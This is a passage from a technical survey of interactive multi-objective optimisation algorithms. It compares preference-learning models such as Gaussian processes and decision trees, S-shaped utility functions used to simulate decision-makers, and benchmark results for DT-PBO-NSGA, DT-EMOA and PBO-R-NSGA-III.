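where K is the matrix of kernel values between those solutions and the sum runs over all the answers. It then approximates the posterior by a normal distribution centred on this minimum. The covariance matrix is (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ contains the second derivatives of the likelihood term, including its minus sign, at the minimum. The more sharply the likelihood curves there, the less uncertainty remains.

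Suppose ℓ and σ are both 0.5, and the only answer so far is that B is better than A. The most probable utilities are 0.24 for B and −0.24 for A. C gets 0.28 because it resembles B more than it resembles A, but the standard deviation of the gap between C and B is 0.88, so the probability that C is better than B is 52%. After the same answer, a weighted sum would rank C above B with certainty. If the decision-maker then says that B is better than C, the estimates become 0.49 for B and 0.05 for both A and C.

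An algorithm can use the model's uncertainty to choose informative questions, with a rule such as qEUBO. PBO-R-NSGA-III otherwise makes limited use of the model. It searches along a reference direction in the space of objectives, starting with a balanced direction and a wide region around it. Once it has some answers, it switches to the direction of the best point the model has found and cuts the parameter that controls the region's width from 1.0 to 0.1. A small error in that point can leave the most preferred solution outside the narrower region.

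A Gaussian process can also predict the objectives when each simulation takes a lot of computation. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) fits one Gaussian process to each objective and another to the decision-maker's comparisons.

### Searching around the chosen solution

Koksalan and Karahan (2010), in *An interactive territory defining evolutionary algorithm*, use no utility estimate. Their algorithm, iTDEA, surrounds each solution with a territory in which it accepts no other solution. Karahan (2008), in *Preference-Based Flexible Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, introduced territories to keep solutions spread out without a separate step such as crowding distance. In iTDEA, the decision-maker picks the best of a few representative solutions, and the algorithm uses smaller territories in that part of the front so that more solutions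 fit there.

Suppose each territory extends 0.1 in every direction. A new car that scores (0.55, 0.45, 0.5) falls within B's territory, so the algorithm rejects it. If the decision-maker picks B and nearby territories shrink to 0.02, the algorithm can keep both cars.

iTDEA uses the chosen solution's favourable weights to decide which solutions count as nearby, as Li and colleagues describe. These are the Chebyshev weights that select the solution, found as in the first section. Here they only mark a place on the front, so the decision-maker's utility function doesn't have to be a Chebyshev function.

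iTDEA does assume that better solutions lie close to the best one in the sample. If the sample contains only A, C and D, a decision-maker who would prefer B has to pick one of the extremes, and the search then becomes finer around that extreme instead of around B. The algorithm still covers the rest of the front coarsely, so a later sample may include a solution similar to B.

*Data-Efficient Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization Using ParEGO* (Heidari, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to problems with simulations that need a lot of computation. After the decision-maker picks the best solution so far, one of the paper's methods multiplies each of that solution's weights by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, then rescales them to add up to 1. If the decision-maker picks B, every new weight lies between 0.31 and 0.36. The method tries five such sets of weights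 before it asks the decision-maker again.

### Trees that compare differences

A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether safety is above 0.4, and each path through the tests ends in a prediction. *An Interactive Decision Tree-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2023) describes DT-EMOA, which uses a tree to predict which of two solutions the decision-maker would prefer. The algorithm uses these predictions to decide which solutions survive each generation, in a way meant to cancel out errors in individual predictions.

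The tree's input is the difference between the two solutions' scores. B scores 0.4 lower than A on lightness, 0.3 higher on safety and the same on comfort. When the decision-maker prefers B, the tree learns that a difference of (−0.4, +0.3, 0) is an improvement. But a car that scores (0.1, 0.8, 0.5) differs from B by the same amounts. The tree must therefore predict that the decision-maker prefers this car to B, even if they chose B because it had no serious weakness.

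Quadt and colleagues point out that learning from differences assumes a constant trade-off between objectives over their whole range. If only differences matter, any continuous utility function ranks solutions the same way as a weighted sum. A tree can differ somewhat from a weighted sum, because its predictions change in jumps and needn't be consistent with each other. But it can't learn that an extra 0.3 of safety is worth more in an unsafe car than in a safe one.

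Shavarani, Golabi and Idoumghar (2025), in *Integrating Active Learning for Improved Preference Modeling*, replace the single tree with a random forest, which is a large set of trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. In their algorithm, RF-EMOA, disagreement among the trees shows which pairs are worth asking about. A pair of cars that splits 100 trees 52 to 48 is worth a question, but there is little point in asking if 95 of them favour the same car. The input is still the difference between the two cars, so a forest, like a single tree, cannot distinguish between pairs that have the same difference.

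### A tree over the objective values

DT-PBO-NSGA, which Quadt and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids this blind spot by applying the tests to the objective values themselves. The tree cuts the space of objectives into boxes and gives each box a utility. Ordinary regression trees choose their cuts using numerical labels, but comparisons don't provide any, so Quadt and colleagues score each possible cut by how well it separates preferred solutions from rejected ones.

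For each comparison, let Z be +1 if the preferred solution is at or above the threshold and the rejected one is below it, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both are on the same side. For N comparisons, the score of the cut is

S = |Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N| / N

A score of 1 means that every preferred solution is on one side and every rejected one on the other.

Their worked example uses ZDT1, a test problem with two objectives to minimise. The three solutions have values of about (0.2, 0.55), (0.4, 0.37) and (0.8, 0.11), and their names are left, middle and right. The simulated decision-maker prefers middle to left, middle to right, and left to right. On the first objective, a cut can go at 0.3 or at 0.6:

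| Comparison | Z for a cut at 0.3 | Z for a cut at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle over left | +1 | 0 |
| Middle over right | 0 | −1 |
| Left over right | −1 | −1 |
| Score | 0 | 2/3 |

The algorithm cuts at 0.6 and sets aside the two comparisons this separates. Only the comparison of middle over left remains, so the algorithm cuts next at 0.3, which completes the tree. Setting comparisons aside keeps the tree small because the tree stops growing when there are no more comparisons to separate.

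The algorithm then uses all three answers again to estimate a utility for each box. As with the Gaussian process, it combines a normal prior with the probit model and a Laplace approximation. But the prior treats the boxes as independent, so two neighbouring boxes can have very different utilities. This suits a decision-maker whose preferences change sharply at a threshold. Only differences in utility matter, so the algorithm requires the utilities to add up to zero. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and σ = 0.5, the same ratio as in the published experiments, the box containing middle gets 0.61, the one containing left gets 0 and the one containing right gets −0.61.

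Two solutions in the same box have the same estimated utility, so qEUBO alone would never ask the decision-maker to compare them, and the best box would never shrink. Quadt and colleagues therefore add a term to the qEUBO score for pairs inside the best box. The term is λ times how much the answer would change that box's splitting score, averaged over the two possible answers. A larger λ makes the algorithm focus more on refining the best box.

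As the population moves into that box, the algorithm also needs solutions from elsewhere to ask the decision-maker about, so it keeps an archive, twice the size of the population, that covers the whole front. If a later answer makes another box the best, the archive already contains solutions near it.

The boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so they fit some preferences poorly. If someone accepts any car whose lightness and safety add up to at least 1, the boundary between accepted and rejected cars is diagonal, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase. Each step requires another cut, which needs answers from the decision-maker to support it.

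### What monotonicity adds

A utility function is monotone if improving a score never lowers utility. In *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026), the decision-maker specifies such a function for each objective in advance. The additive functions in NEMO are monotone by construction, but most of the flexible models in this section are not.

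In the Gaussian process example with both answers, a car that scores 0.7 on everything has an estimated utility of 0.34. B scores 0.5 on everything but has a higher estimate, 0.49, because the decision-maker chose B and the answers give little information about better cars. One remedy is to change the prior mean from zero to an increasing function, such as the sum of the three scores. The estimates are then 2.47 for the car that scores 0.7, 2.04 for B, and 1.65 each for A and C. Another remedy is to add made-up answers that rank every solution above a car with the worst possible scores and below one with the best. Both remedies make the model more likely to be monotonic but do not guarantee it.

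Imposing monotonicity strictly also means that each answer can settle more comparisons. If the decision-maker prefers B to A, any car that dominates B must also be better than A and everything that A dominates. This keeps early answers useful as the search finds better solutions. If A and B are both on the final front, however, monotonicity settles no further comparisons there, because no solution on the front dominates B or is dominated by A.

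On the front, monotonicity helps by ruling out models that fit the answers for the wrong reason. With three objectives, the weights in a linear model can have eight combinations of signs (ignoring zeros), and monotonicity allows only one. In the BCEMOA example, it would exclude the weights of −10. No permitted weights would then fit both answers, which would show that the linear kernel was wrong. Battiti and Passerini explain that such a restriction is hard to combine with kernels because the method never handles the feature weights directly, so they rely on sorting by dominance instead.

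DT-PBO-NSGA doesn't require its tree to be monotone either, so it could learn to favour heavier cars in the crash problem from the first section. A monotone tree could not contain that rule and would have to describe the same region with tighter limits on deceleration and cabin intrusion. Quadt and colleagues expect that requiring monotonicity would reduce the number of answers needed from the decision-maker, since the algorithm would no longer have to use comparisons to learn that better scores are preferable.

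### Answers needed and readability

The table gives each algorithm's main assumption and how easy its model is to read. The ratings come from Quadt and colleagues, who designed the last algorithm.

| Algorithm | Assumption in place of a formula | Question | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCEMOA | Smooth utility, with a kernel chosen from the answers | Ranking or pairwise comparisons | Low |
| Neural ranking | A small network can represent utility | Pairwise comparisons | Low |
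| PBO-R-NSGA-III | Similar solutions have similar utility | Pairwise comparisons | Low |
| iTDEA | Better solutions lie near the chosen one | Best of a set | Medium |
| DT-EMOA | Only differences in scores matter | Ranking | High |
| RF-EMOA | Only differences in scores matter | Pairwise comparisons | Medium |
| DT-PBO-NSGA | Utility is constant within boxes | Pairwise comparisons | High |

The number of answers needed from the decision-maker varies widely between methods. Li and colleagues consult the decision-maker every ten generations, each time showing ten solutions and asking for all 45 pairwise comparisons. Ten consultations would mean 450 comparisons, far more than most people would tolerate. BCEMOA can need much less information when preferences are simple. When the hidden utility functions were linear, five ranked solutions were enough for one type of problem with up to four objectives.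 In the experiments by Quadt and colleagues, DT-PBO-NSGA and PBO-R-NSGA-III used between 8 and 20 comparisons in total.

Those experiments treat a ranking of four solutions given to DT-EMOA as equal to three comparisons given to the other two algorithms. Three comparisons are enough to describe a ranking that is already known, but finding the ranking can take five, and it gives DT-EMOA six pairs to learn from. DT-EMOA therefore gets more information in each round.

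The two trees rated as highly readable show different things. The tree in DT-EMOA shows why one solution beats another, such as a gain in safety that outweighs a loss of lightness, but not which solutions are good overall. The tree in DT-PBO-NSGA shows the best region and its limits, so a team can check them against what it wants. Neither a forest of 100 trees nor a Gaussian process is as easy to inspect.

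### Contradictory answers

Most of these models can handle contradictory answers without deleting any. Suppose the decision-maker prefers car B to car A twice and A to B once. If BCEMOA puts B ahead by 1, the two answers for B have ξ = 0 and the other has ξ = 2. A tie would give all three answers ξ = 1, for a higher total of 3, so BCEMOA follows the majority. In DT-PBO-NSGA, a cut between the two cars scores 1/3. If no other cut scores higher, the method separates the cars and gives B's box the higher utility. If the decision-maker instead chooses each car once and gives no other answers, both methods treat the cars as equal.

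All three algorithms tested by Quadt and colleagues still performed fairly well when the simulated answers contained moderate random noise. For noisier answers, they recommend a smaller λ in DT-PBO-NSGA, so that the algorithm uses fewer questions to refine a box that may be wrong. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) reports that BCEMOA can also give old answers less weight when preferences change over time. iTDEA has no model in which answers could conflict, but it also cannot use earlier choices to outweigh a careless one.

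In a flexible model, answers about one part of the front may do little to correct a mistake in another. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, a mistaken preference for car A over car B raises the estimated utility of cars similar to A, and only further answers about such cars can lower it again. If the decision-maker gives only a dozen answers, spread over three or more objectives, they may never see such a car again.

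## What makes a utility function realistic

Most tests of these algorithms use simulated decision-makers, so the results depend on the hidden utility function that researchers choose. Weighted sums and Chebyshev functions are common choices because they are simple. Work in psychology instead suggests an S-curve for each objective, steepest around the level a person regards as normal or acceptable.

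### Why researchers simulate decision-makers

Experiments with people have a limited scope. Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2021) explain in *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms* that it is hard to separate one human bias from another, and to repeat an experiment often enough, with enough people, to trust the results. People also learn about a problem while using one algorithm, so they already know roughly what is attainable when they try the next.

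The number of answers needed is another obstacle. Quadt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 265 combinations of a problem and a type of utility function, running each 50 times. With 8 to 20 questions per run, that comes to about 202,000 pairwise comparisons for one algorithm. At the 2.8 seconds per comparison that Chen and colleagues measured, a person would need 157 hours without a break. Shavarani and colleagues' 2024 study of changing preferences took more than four million runs.

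With a simulated decision-maker, researchers can also score the result exactly, as in Ceyhan's experiments, because they can calculate the utility of any solution. Human participants can say whether they are satisfied, but usually not whether they would have preferred a solution they never saw.

*Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO* (López-Ibáñez and Knowles, 2015) turned this practice into a general framework. Its machine decision-maker combines a hidden utility function with imperfections taken from earlier models of human bias and inconsistency. A researcher can run the same algorithm with and without an imperfection and attribute the difference to it, which is rarely possible with people. López-Ibáñez and Knowles called the result only "somewhat realistic" and demonstrated it on one interactive evolutionary algorithm.

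The framework still needs a utility function, and according to Shavarani and colleagues, studies up to 2021 had used simple ones. A typical example is the sum of squared shortfalls from the ideal, where a smaller sum is better. Raising a score from 0 to 0.1 reduces this sum by 0.19, raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 reduces it by 0.11, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 reduces it by 0.01. Improving the worst score by a given amount therefore always helps most, and no level has special importance.

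### Reference levels, losses and gains

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes people's choices differently. It has three features that matter here.

A realistic utility function has a reference level, because people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a starting point, such as what they have now or what they expect. If a buyer's current car scores 0.5 for safety, a car that scores 0.4 feels like a loss, even if 0.4 is generally a good score.

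Losses also count more than gains of the same size. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 bothers the buyer more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 pleases them. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices between gambles that losses count about 2.25 times as much.

Finally, sensitivity diminishes with distance from the reference level. Rising from 0.5 to 0.6 matters more than rising from 0.8 to 0.9, and falling from 0.5 to 0.4 matters more than falling from 0.2 to 0.1. The utility curve is therefore S-shaped, getting steeper up to the reference level and flattening above it. The squared-shortfall function fits this pattern above the reference level but not below it, where changes among the lowest scores matter most.

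### Stewart's function

Stewart built these ideas into a marginal utility function for simulated decision-makers. For an objective with score z and reference level τ, it is

u(z) = λ(e^(αz) − 1) / (e^(ατ) − 1) for z up to τ

u(z) = λ + (1 − λ)(1 − e^(−β(z − τ))) / (1 − e^(−β(1 − τ))) for z above τ

The utility of a solution is the weighted sum of these values over all objectives, so the function is additive. Each objective can have its own parameters:

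- τ is the reference level.
- λ is the utility of a score exactly at the reference level. The worst score is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.
- α sets how sharply the curve bends below the reference level.
- β does the same above it.

The formula always produces diminishing sensitivity on both sides of the reference level, but it does not always make losses weigh more than gains. A fall of d below the reference level lowers utility by λ(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−ατ)), while a rise of d above it raises utility by (1 − λ)(1 − e^(−βd)) / (1 − e^(−β(1 − τ))). If τ is 0.5 and α equals β, a loss changes utility λ/(1 − λ) times as much as an equal gain. With λ = 0.7, losses count 2.3 times as much as gains, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate. With λ = 0.1, they count only a ninth as much, so the decision-maker is the opposite of loss-averse even though the curve is still S-shaped.

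The same formula can also give an almost straight line, if α and β are close to 0 and λ equals τ. If τ and λ are both close to 0, nearly all of the curve flattens out as scores rise, and if both are close to 1, nearly all of it gets steeper.

This flexibility is useful because people do not seem to want an S-curve for every objective. In the US Air Force study that Smith and Dyer discuss, the analysts had project teams agree on a shape for each attribute's value function, and the results included linear, concave (flattening out), convex (getting steeper) and S-shaped curves. Stewart's function can come close to all four, but a simulation that gives every objective a pronounced S-curve does not represent this variety.

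### Four types of decision-maker

Researchers use the function to simulate four types of decision-maker. Quadt and colleagues describe each type by how far a strength on one objective can compensate for a weakness on another. The table summarises their descriptions and adds example marginal utilities for each type at five scores. The examples use τ = 0.2 for types 1 and 2, τ = 0.7 for types 3 and 4, λ = 0.1 for types 1 and 3, and λ = 0.6 for types 2 and 4, with α = 10 and β = 3 throughout.

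| Type | Preferences | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Readily accepts trade-offs | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Accepts trade-offs, but strongly dislikes falling below a sharp threshold | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Limited compensation; a wide range of scores below a high reference level is about equally bad | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
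| 4 | Limited compensation, with a sharp threshold at a high reference level | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

For type 2, a drop in score from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers utility by 0.55, which is more than a rise from 0.3 to a perfect score adds. For type 3, utility barely changes between 0.1 and 0.5, so an algorithm that asks only about cars in that range would learn very little from a decision-maker whose answers contain some noise.

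With equal weights on lightness, safety and comfort, types 1 and 2 rank car B first among the original five. Types 3 and 4 rank A and C joint first and B below D. B scores 0.5 on all three objectives, so it never reaches the reference level of 0.7. A falls below that level on safety and comfort but scores 0.9 on lightness. A decision-maker who resists compensation can therefore prefer a car with uneven scores if no available car meets the reference level on more than one objective.

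When solutions can meet several reference levels at once, the same types favour balanced solutions. Quadt and colleagues plotted utility along the Pareto front of the test problem ZDT1 for five random examples of each type. For types 3 and 4, a long stretch in the middle of the front was almost equally good, and utility got much worse towards the ends, where one objective falls below its reference level. For types 1 and 2, utility changed more gradually, although type 2 had some sharp steps near the best point. A Chebyshev function had a single kink at the most preferred solution and straight lines on either side.

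A description such as "limited compensation" does not by itself determine which solutions a decision-maker will like, because that also depends on where the reference levels lie relative to what is attainable.

### The same trade-off, accepted once and refused once

An S-curve can make someone accept an exchange in one part of the front and refuse exactly the same exchange in another. Suppose only lightness and safety matter, with equal weights, and both have τ = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and α = β = 10. The marginal utilities are then:

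| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.673 | 0.883 | 0.990 |

The decision-maker first compares a car that scores 0.6 on both objectives with one that scores (0.9, 0.3). The balanced car has the higher utility, 0.67 to 0.50. They then compare a car that scores 0.4 on both with one that scores (0.7, 0.1), and the unbalanced car has the higher utility, 0.44 to 0.04.

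In both comparisons, the lopsided car has 0.3 more lightness and 0.3 less safety. In the first, lightness is above its reference level in both cars, but safety is below its reference level only in the lopsided car. In the second, safety is below its reference level in both cars, but lightness is above its reference level only in the lopsided car.

A model that uses only differences receives the same input, (0.3, −0.3), in both cases. The first answer implies that this change makes a car worse, and the second that it makes a car better. No weighted sum can fit both answers, because the first requires safety to have more weight than lightness and the second requires the reverse. DT-EMOA and RF-EMOA, the tree-based algorithms that learn from differences, have the same problem. A tree could label both (0.3, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3) as improvements, but it would then predict that each car in a pair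 beats the other.

Both answers come from an additive function, so they involve no interaction between objectives. A difference-based model does not account for the starting point of the exchange. The general additive family in NEMO does, and it can fit both answers.

The S shape is enough to cause the reversal, which doesn't depend on this example's unrealistic weighting of gains above losses. If λ is raised to 0.7, losses count 2.3 times as much as gains, and the decision-maker still chooses the balanced car in the first comparison, by 0.89 to 0.54, and the lopsided one in the second, by 0.48 to 0.25.

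Chebyshev functions can fit these two answers if lightness has the right amount of extra weight. But this decision-maker values both objectives equally, so they also prefer (0.1, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.4). They therefore like both extremes better than the car halfway between them, which no Chebyshev function or Lα-norm can represent, as an earlier section showed. The squared-shortfall function with equal weights would choose the balanced car every time, so testing an algorithm only on such functions never exposes it to this kind of preference.

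### Neural networks as decision-makers

A utility function can be used to compare solutions, but it does not directly provide the classes of objectives that a method such as NIMBUS requires. *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures* (Yadav and Deb, 2026) uses two neural networks to produce these classes.

Both networks take as input the design variables of a Pareto-optimal solution, such as the thickness of each panel in a car. The first network assigns each objective to one of the NIMBUS classes, excluding the class for objectives that may change freely. The second network supplies the levels that some classes need. A separate formula ranks the solutions seen so far, and the session can end when no objective needs to improve further.

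Each pair of networks represents one decision-maker with one target solution on one problem. If the target is car B and the current solution is car A, lightness may get worse, safety should improve and comfort can stay as it is. The rule for setting the levels includes random variation to imitate imprecise human answers. The networks have learned the target implicitly, so they can produce answers without access to it, and the interactive method never receives it. Yadav and Deb plan to distribute trained networks with a set of test problems so researchers can compare methods under the same conditions.

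A companion report, *Modified GUESS Approach* (Yadav and Deb, 2026), uses the networks to compare versions of GUESS, a method that moves towards the preferred solution through a series of reference points. The original version draws each reference point at random from within the current bounds. One modified version draws each point close to the current solution and does not use the second network.

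In one run on a two-objective problem, the original version went through five solutions before the simulated decision-maker was satisfied, while the modified version reached the same final solution in three. Over ten problems with 11 runs each, the modified version needed fewer consultations on nine. On a car crash problem, the average number of consultations fell from 2.82 to 2.45. The modified version's success rate was higher on three problems and lower on three others, falling from 82% to 55% on DTLZ7.

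The experiment is repeatable and hides the target from the method, but using machine learning does not make the decision-maker more human. Yadav and Deb generated the training data from computed Pareto fronts, not people's answers. The networks imitate a rule that compares each objective with a target and adds some randomness. They do not respond more steeply to losses than to gains, and because the target is always attainable, there is never a choice about which requirement to give up. The same design could be trained on real answers if someone collected enough of them.

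### How far the realism goes

Shavarani and colleagues describe the sigmoid function as based on "psychologically realistic models from behavioural economics", and Quadt and colleagues write that it "should accurately represent a human decision-maker". Both descriptions are fair for the function's general shape but too strong for the function as a whole.

Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory from choices between gambles, mostly on money. Many people who take a certain gain over a gamble will gamble to avoid a certain loss, which is the main evidence that the curve gets steeper towards the reference level from below. Choosing between designs with known scores involves no gamble, and here the same shape implies that people who must accept shortfalls would rather concentrate them on one objective. With the parameters from the reversal example, a car that scores (0.5, 0.1) has a utility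 of 0.05, while one that scores (0.3, 0.3) has 0.01. Some buyers may have this preference, but willingness to gamble with money is not evidence of it.

The other two features have better support outside gambling. In 1991, Tversky and Kahneman extended reference levels and loss aversion to choices without risk, drawing on findings such as people demanding much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. It is therefore reasonable to expect an engineer used to a certain level of crash safety to resist going below it. Those findings do not show how strongly a professional team would resist when choosing on behalf of customers and under regulations.

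The parameters have even less basis in human data. To create a decision-maker, Quadt and colleagues draw a random point from the Pareto front, select one of the four types and solve an optimisation problem to find matching parameters. With five objectives, a decision-maker has 20 curve parameters and four free weights, none of which comes from a person. In their 2024 study, Shavarani and colleagues used Chebyshev and quadratic functions and chose the weights by hand to place the most preferred solution as far as possible from the corners of the front.

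Random sampling is a sensible way to test an algorithm on many different preferences, but it doesn't show how common those preferences are. The algorithm's average performance over the four types predicts its performance for real users well only if the types are about equally common among those users, or if the algorithm does equally well on all four types.

The link between the reference level and the front is also artificial. Stewart's function requires scores between 0 and 1, so Quadt and colleagues rescale each objective, giving 95% of the scale to the range from its best to its worst value on the front and the remaining 5% to anything worse. A real buyer's reference level might come from their current car, a competitor's model or a legal limit. It could be so low that every solution on the front meets it, or too high for any of them to meet. The reference level's position relative to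 the front can decide whether someone prefers a balanced design or an extreme one, as the ranking of car B showed.

Stewart's 1996 study does not fill these gaps, because its decision-makers were simulated too. A stronger test would ask real decision-makers to make the two comparisons from the reversal example, with scores adjusted to their own reference levels. This would take each person only a few seconds. No weighted sum could describe the preferences of anyone who chose the balanced car in the first comparison and the lopsided car in the second.

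## How interactive algorithms perform on realistic utility functions

In 2021, Shavarani and colleagues tested two leading interactive algorithms on simulated decision-makers with S-shaped utility functions. Neither algorithm consistently found the most preferred solution, even though the problems were well-known benchmarks with only two or three objectives. Later studies, which added more objectives, newer algorithms and other utility functions, also found that interactive algorithms often miss the most preferred solution. In those studies, the S-shape is only part of the reason, and the ranking of the algorithms depends heavily on how researchers measure success.

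### Early tests

An algorithm that does not succeed consistently may still succeed in many runs. To find out how much the shape of the utility function matters, one has to run the same algorithm with different functions. Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger (2022), in *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction*, did this with BCEMOA, the algorithm based on support vector ranking. They used a Chebyshev function and three quadratic functions from BCEMOA's original tests, such as

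U = 0.44f₁² + 0.14f₂² + 0.09f₁f₂ + 0.33f₁

Here f₁ and f₂ are objectives to minimise, and a lower U is better. If f₂ is 0.5, a small increase in f₁ raises U about three times as much when f₁ is 1 as when it is 0. This effect changes steadily and never gets close to zero, so comparisons are informative everywhere on the front. The slope of an S-curve can vary much more. For example, the curve of the type 3 decision-maker in the previous section is almost flat between scores of 0.1 and 0.5.

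The researchers compared plain BCEMOA with a version that uses the decision-maker's rankings to detect and drop irrelevant objectives. The problems had 4, 10 or 20 objectives, but the simulated decision-maker's utility depended on only two of them. On the DTLZ problems, the decision-maker ranked five solutions per round for one, three or six rounds. The search ran for 500 generations in total, and the researchers averaged the utility of the returned solution over 40 runs.

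When the search started with all four objectives of DTLZ1, dropping irrelevant ones barely changed the results with the quadratic functions but improved them with the less smooth Chebyshev function. With 10 or 20 objectives, the version of BCEMOA that drops objectives did better than plain BCEMOA and as well as a search that used the hidden utility function directly. An algorithm can therefore miss the best solution because it spends effort on objectives that don't matter to the decision-maker, whatever the shape of the utility function.

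Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2024), in *On Benchmarking Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Algorithms*, extended the tests with S-shaped functions to as many as ten objectives and again found shortcomings in well-known algorithms. Members of the same group had meanwhile designed DT-EMOA, which learns a decision tree from differences between solutions. In 2023 they tested it with Chebyshev and S-shaped functions on problems with 2 to 10 objectives, controlling the number of interactions and simulating various biases (*An Interactive Decision Tree-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithm*). DT-EMOA learned the preferences better than some well-known interactive methods and returned solutions with better utility.

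Results for ten objectives are more informative about algorithms than about their use with people. Quadt and colleagues used no more than five objectives in their own tests because they interpreted the psychological research as showing that people cannot reliably compare whole solutions with more.

### The October 2026 comparison

Quadt and colleagues tested DT-EMOA against PBO-R-NSGA-III, which learns a Gaussian process, and their own algorithm, DT-PBO-NSGA, which divides the objective space into boxes. They used five ZDT problems with two objectives, and seven DTLZ and nine WFG problems, each in versions with three, four and five objectives. They paired each of these 53 cases with a Chebyshev function and the four types of Stewart function, and ran each algorithm on all 265 combinations with 50 simulated decision-makers.

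The population size was 32 for two objectives and increased by 32 for each additional objective. The search first ran without preferences for 300 to 2,000 generations, depending on the problem. It then went through the four rounds of questions described in the first section, with a total of 8 questions for two objectives and 20 for five.

At the end of each run, the researchers recorded the utility of the best solution in the population and the average utility of all of them. They tested each difference between algorithms for statistical significance. The table shows in how many combinations DT-PBO-NSGA was significantly better, not significantly different, or significantly worse:

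| Measure | Objectives | Against DT-EMOA | Against PBO-R-NSGA-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the population | 2 | 21 / 4 / 0 | 7 / 14 / 4 |
| Average of the population | 3 | 16 / 46 / 18 | 24 / 24 / 32 |
| Average of the population | 4 | 13 / 32 / 35 | 15 / 21 / 44 |
| Average of the population | 5 | 14 / 25 / 41 | 9 / 16 / 55 |
| Best solution | 2 | 25 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 20 / 0 |
| Best solution | 3 | 71 / 8 / 1 | 42 / 28 / 10 |
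| Best solution | 4 | 70 / 9 / 1 | 54 / 18 / 8 |
| Best solution | 5 | 72 / 6 / 2 | 52 / 18 / 10 |

With two objectives, DT-PBO-NSGA and PBO-R-NSGA-III performed about equally well. With four or five, PBO-R-NSGA-III's solutions were usually better on average, but DT-PBO-NSGA's best solution was usually better than PBO-R-NSGA-III's. DT-PBO-NSGA narrows its search more cautiously, so its final population covers a larger part of the front. That population contains more mediocre solutions but is also more likely to contain an excellent one.

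DT-EMOA's best solution was the worse one in 238 of the 265 combinations. Its preference model may not be the only cause. DT-EMOA runs on NSGA-II, which performs poorly with many objectives because almost no solution dominates another. For three or more objectives, the other two algorithms build on NSGA-III, a successor that spreads the population along fixed directions and performs better with many objectives. In one run on DTLZ1 with five objectives, DT-EMOA's search failed regardless of what its preference model had learned. The population drifted to values of about 185 on an objective that never exceeds 0.5 on the true front.

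With two objectives, however, a weak search engine cannot explain the gap, because DT-PBO-NSGA also runs on NSGA-II and still found a significantly better best solution than DT-EMOA in all 25 combinations. On ZDT1, the median utility of the best solution was 0.123 for DT-PBO-NSGA and 0.267 for DT-EMOA, where lower is better.

The 2023 study's favourable results for DT-EMOA don't contradict this, because DT-EMOA was compared with different algorithms and the researchers scored the one solution it returned. But in both studies, the researchers' own algorithm found the best solutions. People usually know best how to configure an algorithm they designed, so a comparison by an independent group would be more convincing. Quadt and colleagues have published their code, which makes such a comparison easier.

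The comparison also leaves out BCEMOA, iTDEA and all the algorithms that fix a family of utility functions in advance. Of the last group, NEMO would be a natural one to include, since its general additive family could in principle fit any Stewart function.

### Results by type of decision-maker

Quadt and colleagues also ranked the three algorithms from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) for each type of utility function. Each cell in the table gives the mean rank for the population's average utility, followed by the mean rank for its best solution.

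| Utility function | DT-PBO-NSGA | PBO-R-NSGA-III | DT-EMOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 2.17 / 1.43 | 1.96 / 2.09 | 1.87 / 2.47 |
| Stewart type 1 | 2.32 / 1.32 | 1.81 / 2.06 | 1.87 / 2.62 |
| Stewart type 2 | 2.42 / 1.45 | 1.91 / 1.94 | 1.68 / 2.60 |
| Stewart type 3 | 2.26 / 1.17 | 1.36 / 1.91 | 2.38 / 2.92 |
| Stewart type 4 | 2.28 / 1.21 | 1.51 / 1.91 | 2.21 / 2.89 |

DT-EMOA ranks first on average utility with Chebyshev functions (1.87) but last with type 3 (2.38). This fits the weakness described earlier, that a model based on differences ignores where an exchange starts. Types 1 and 2 are also S-shaped, but their results are close to those for the Chebyshev function. Types 3 and 4 differ in their high reference level, so "realistic" functions vary too much to be treated as a single level of difficulty.

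Ranks can't show whether DT-EMOA became worse, let alone by how much. The three algorithms' ranks always add up to 6, so one can fall just because another improves. Between the Chebyshev function and type 3, PBO-R-NSGA-III's rank improved from 1.96 to 1.36, a larger change than DT-EMOA's decline.

For the best solution, the order is the same in every row, with DT-PBO-NSGA first and DT-EMOA last. DT-EMOA comes last even with Chebyshev functions, so the high reference levels widen a gap that exists without them.

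### Is a search without questions better?

All three algorithms finished with a worse best solution than plain NSGA, which asks nothing. The table gives the median differences from plain NSGA:

| Algorithm | Average, 4 objectives | Best, 4 objectives | Average, 5 objectives | Best, 5 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-PBO-NSGA | 41% better | 7% worse | 34% better | 22% worse |
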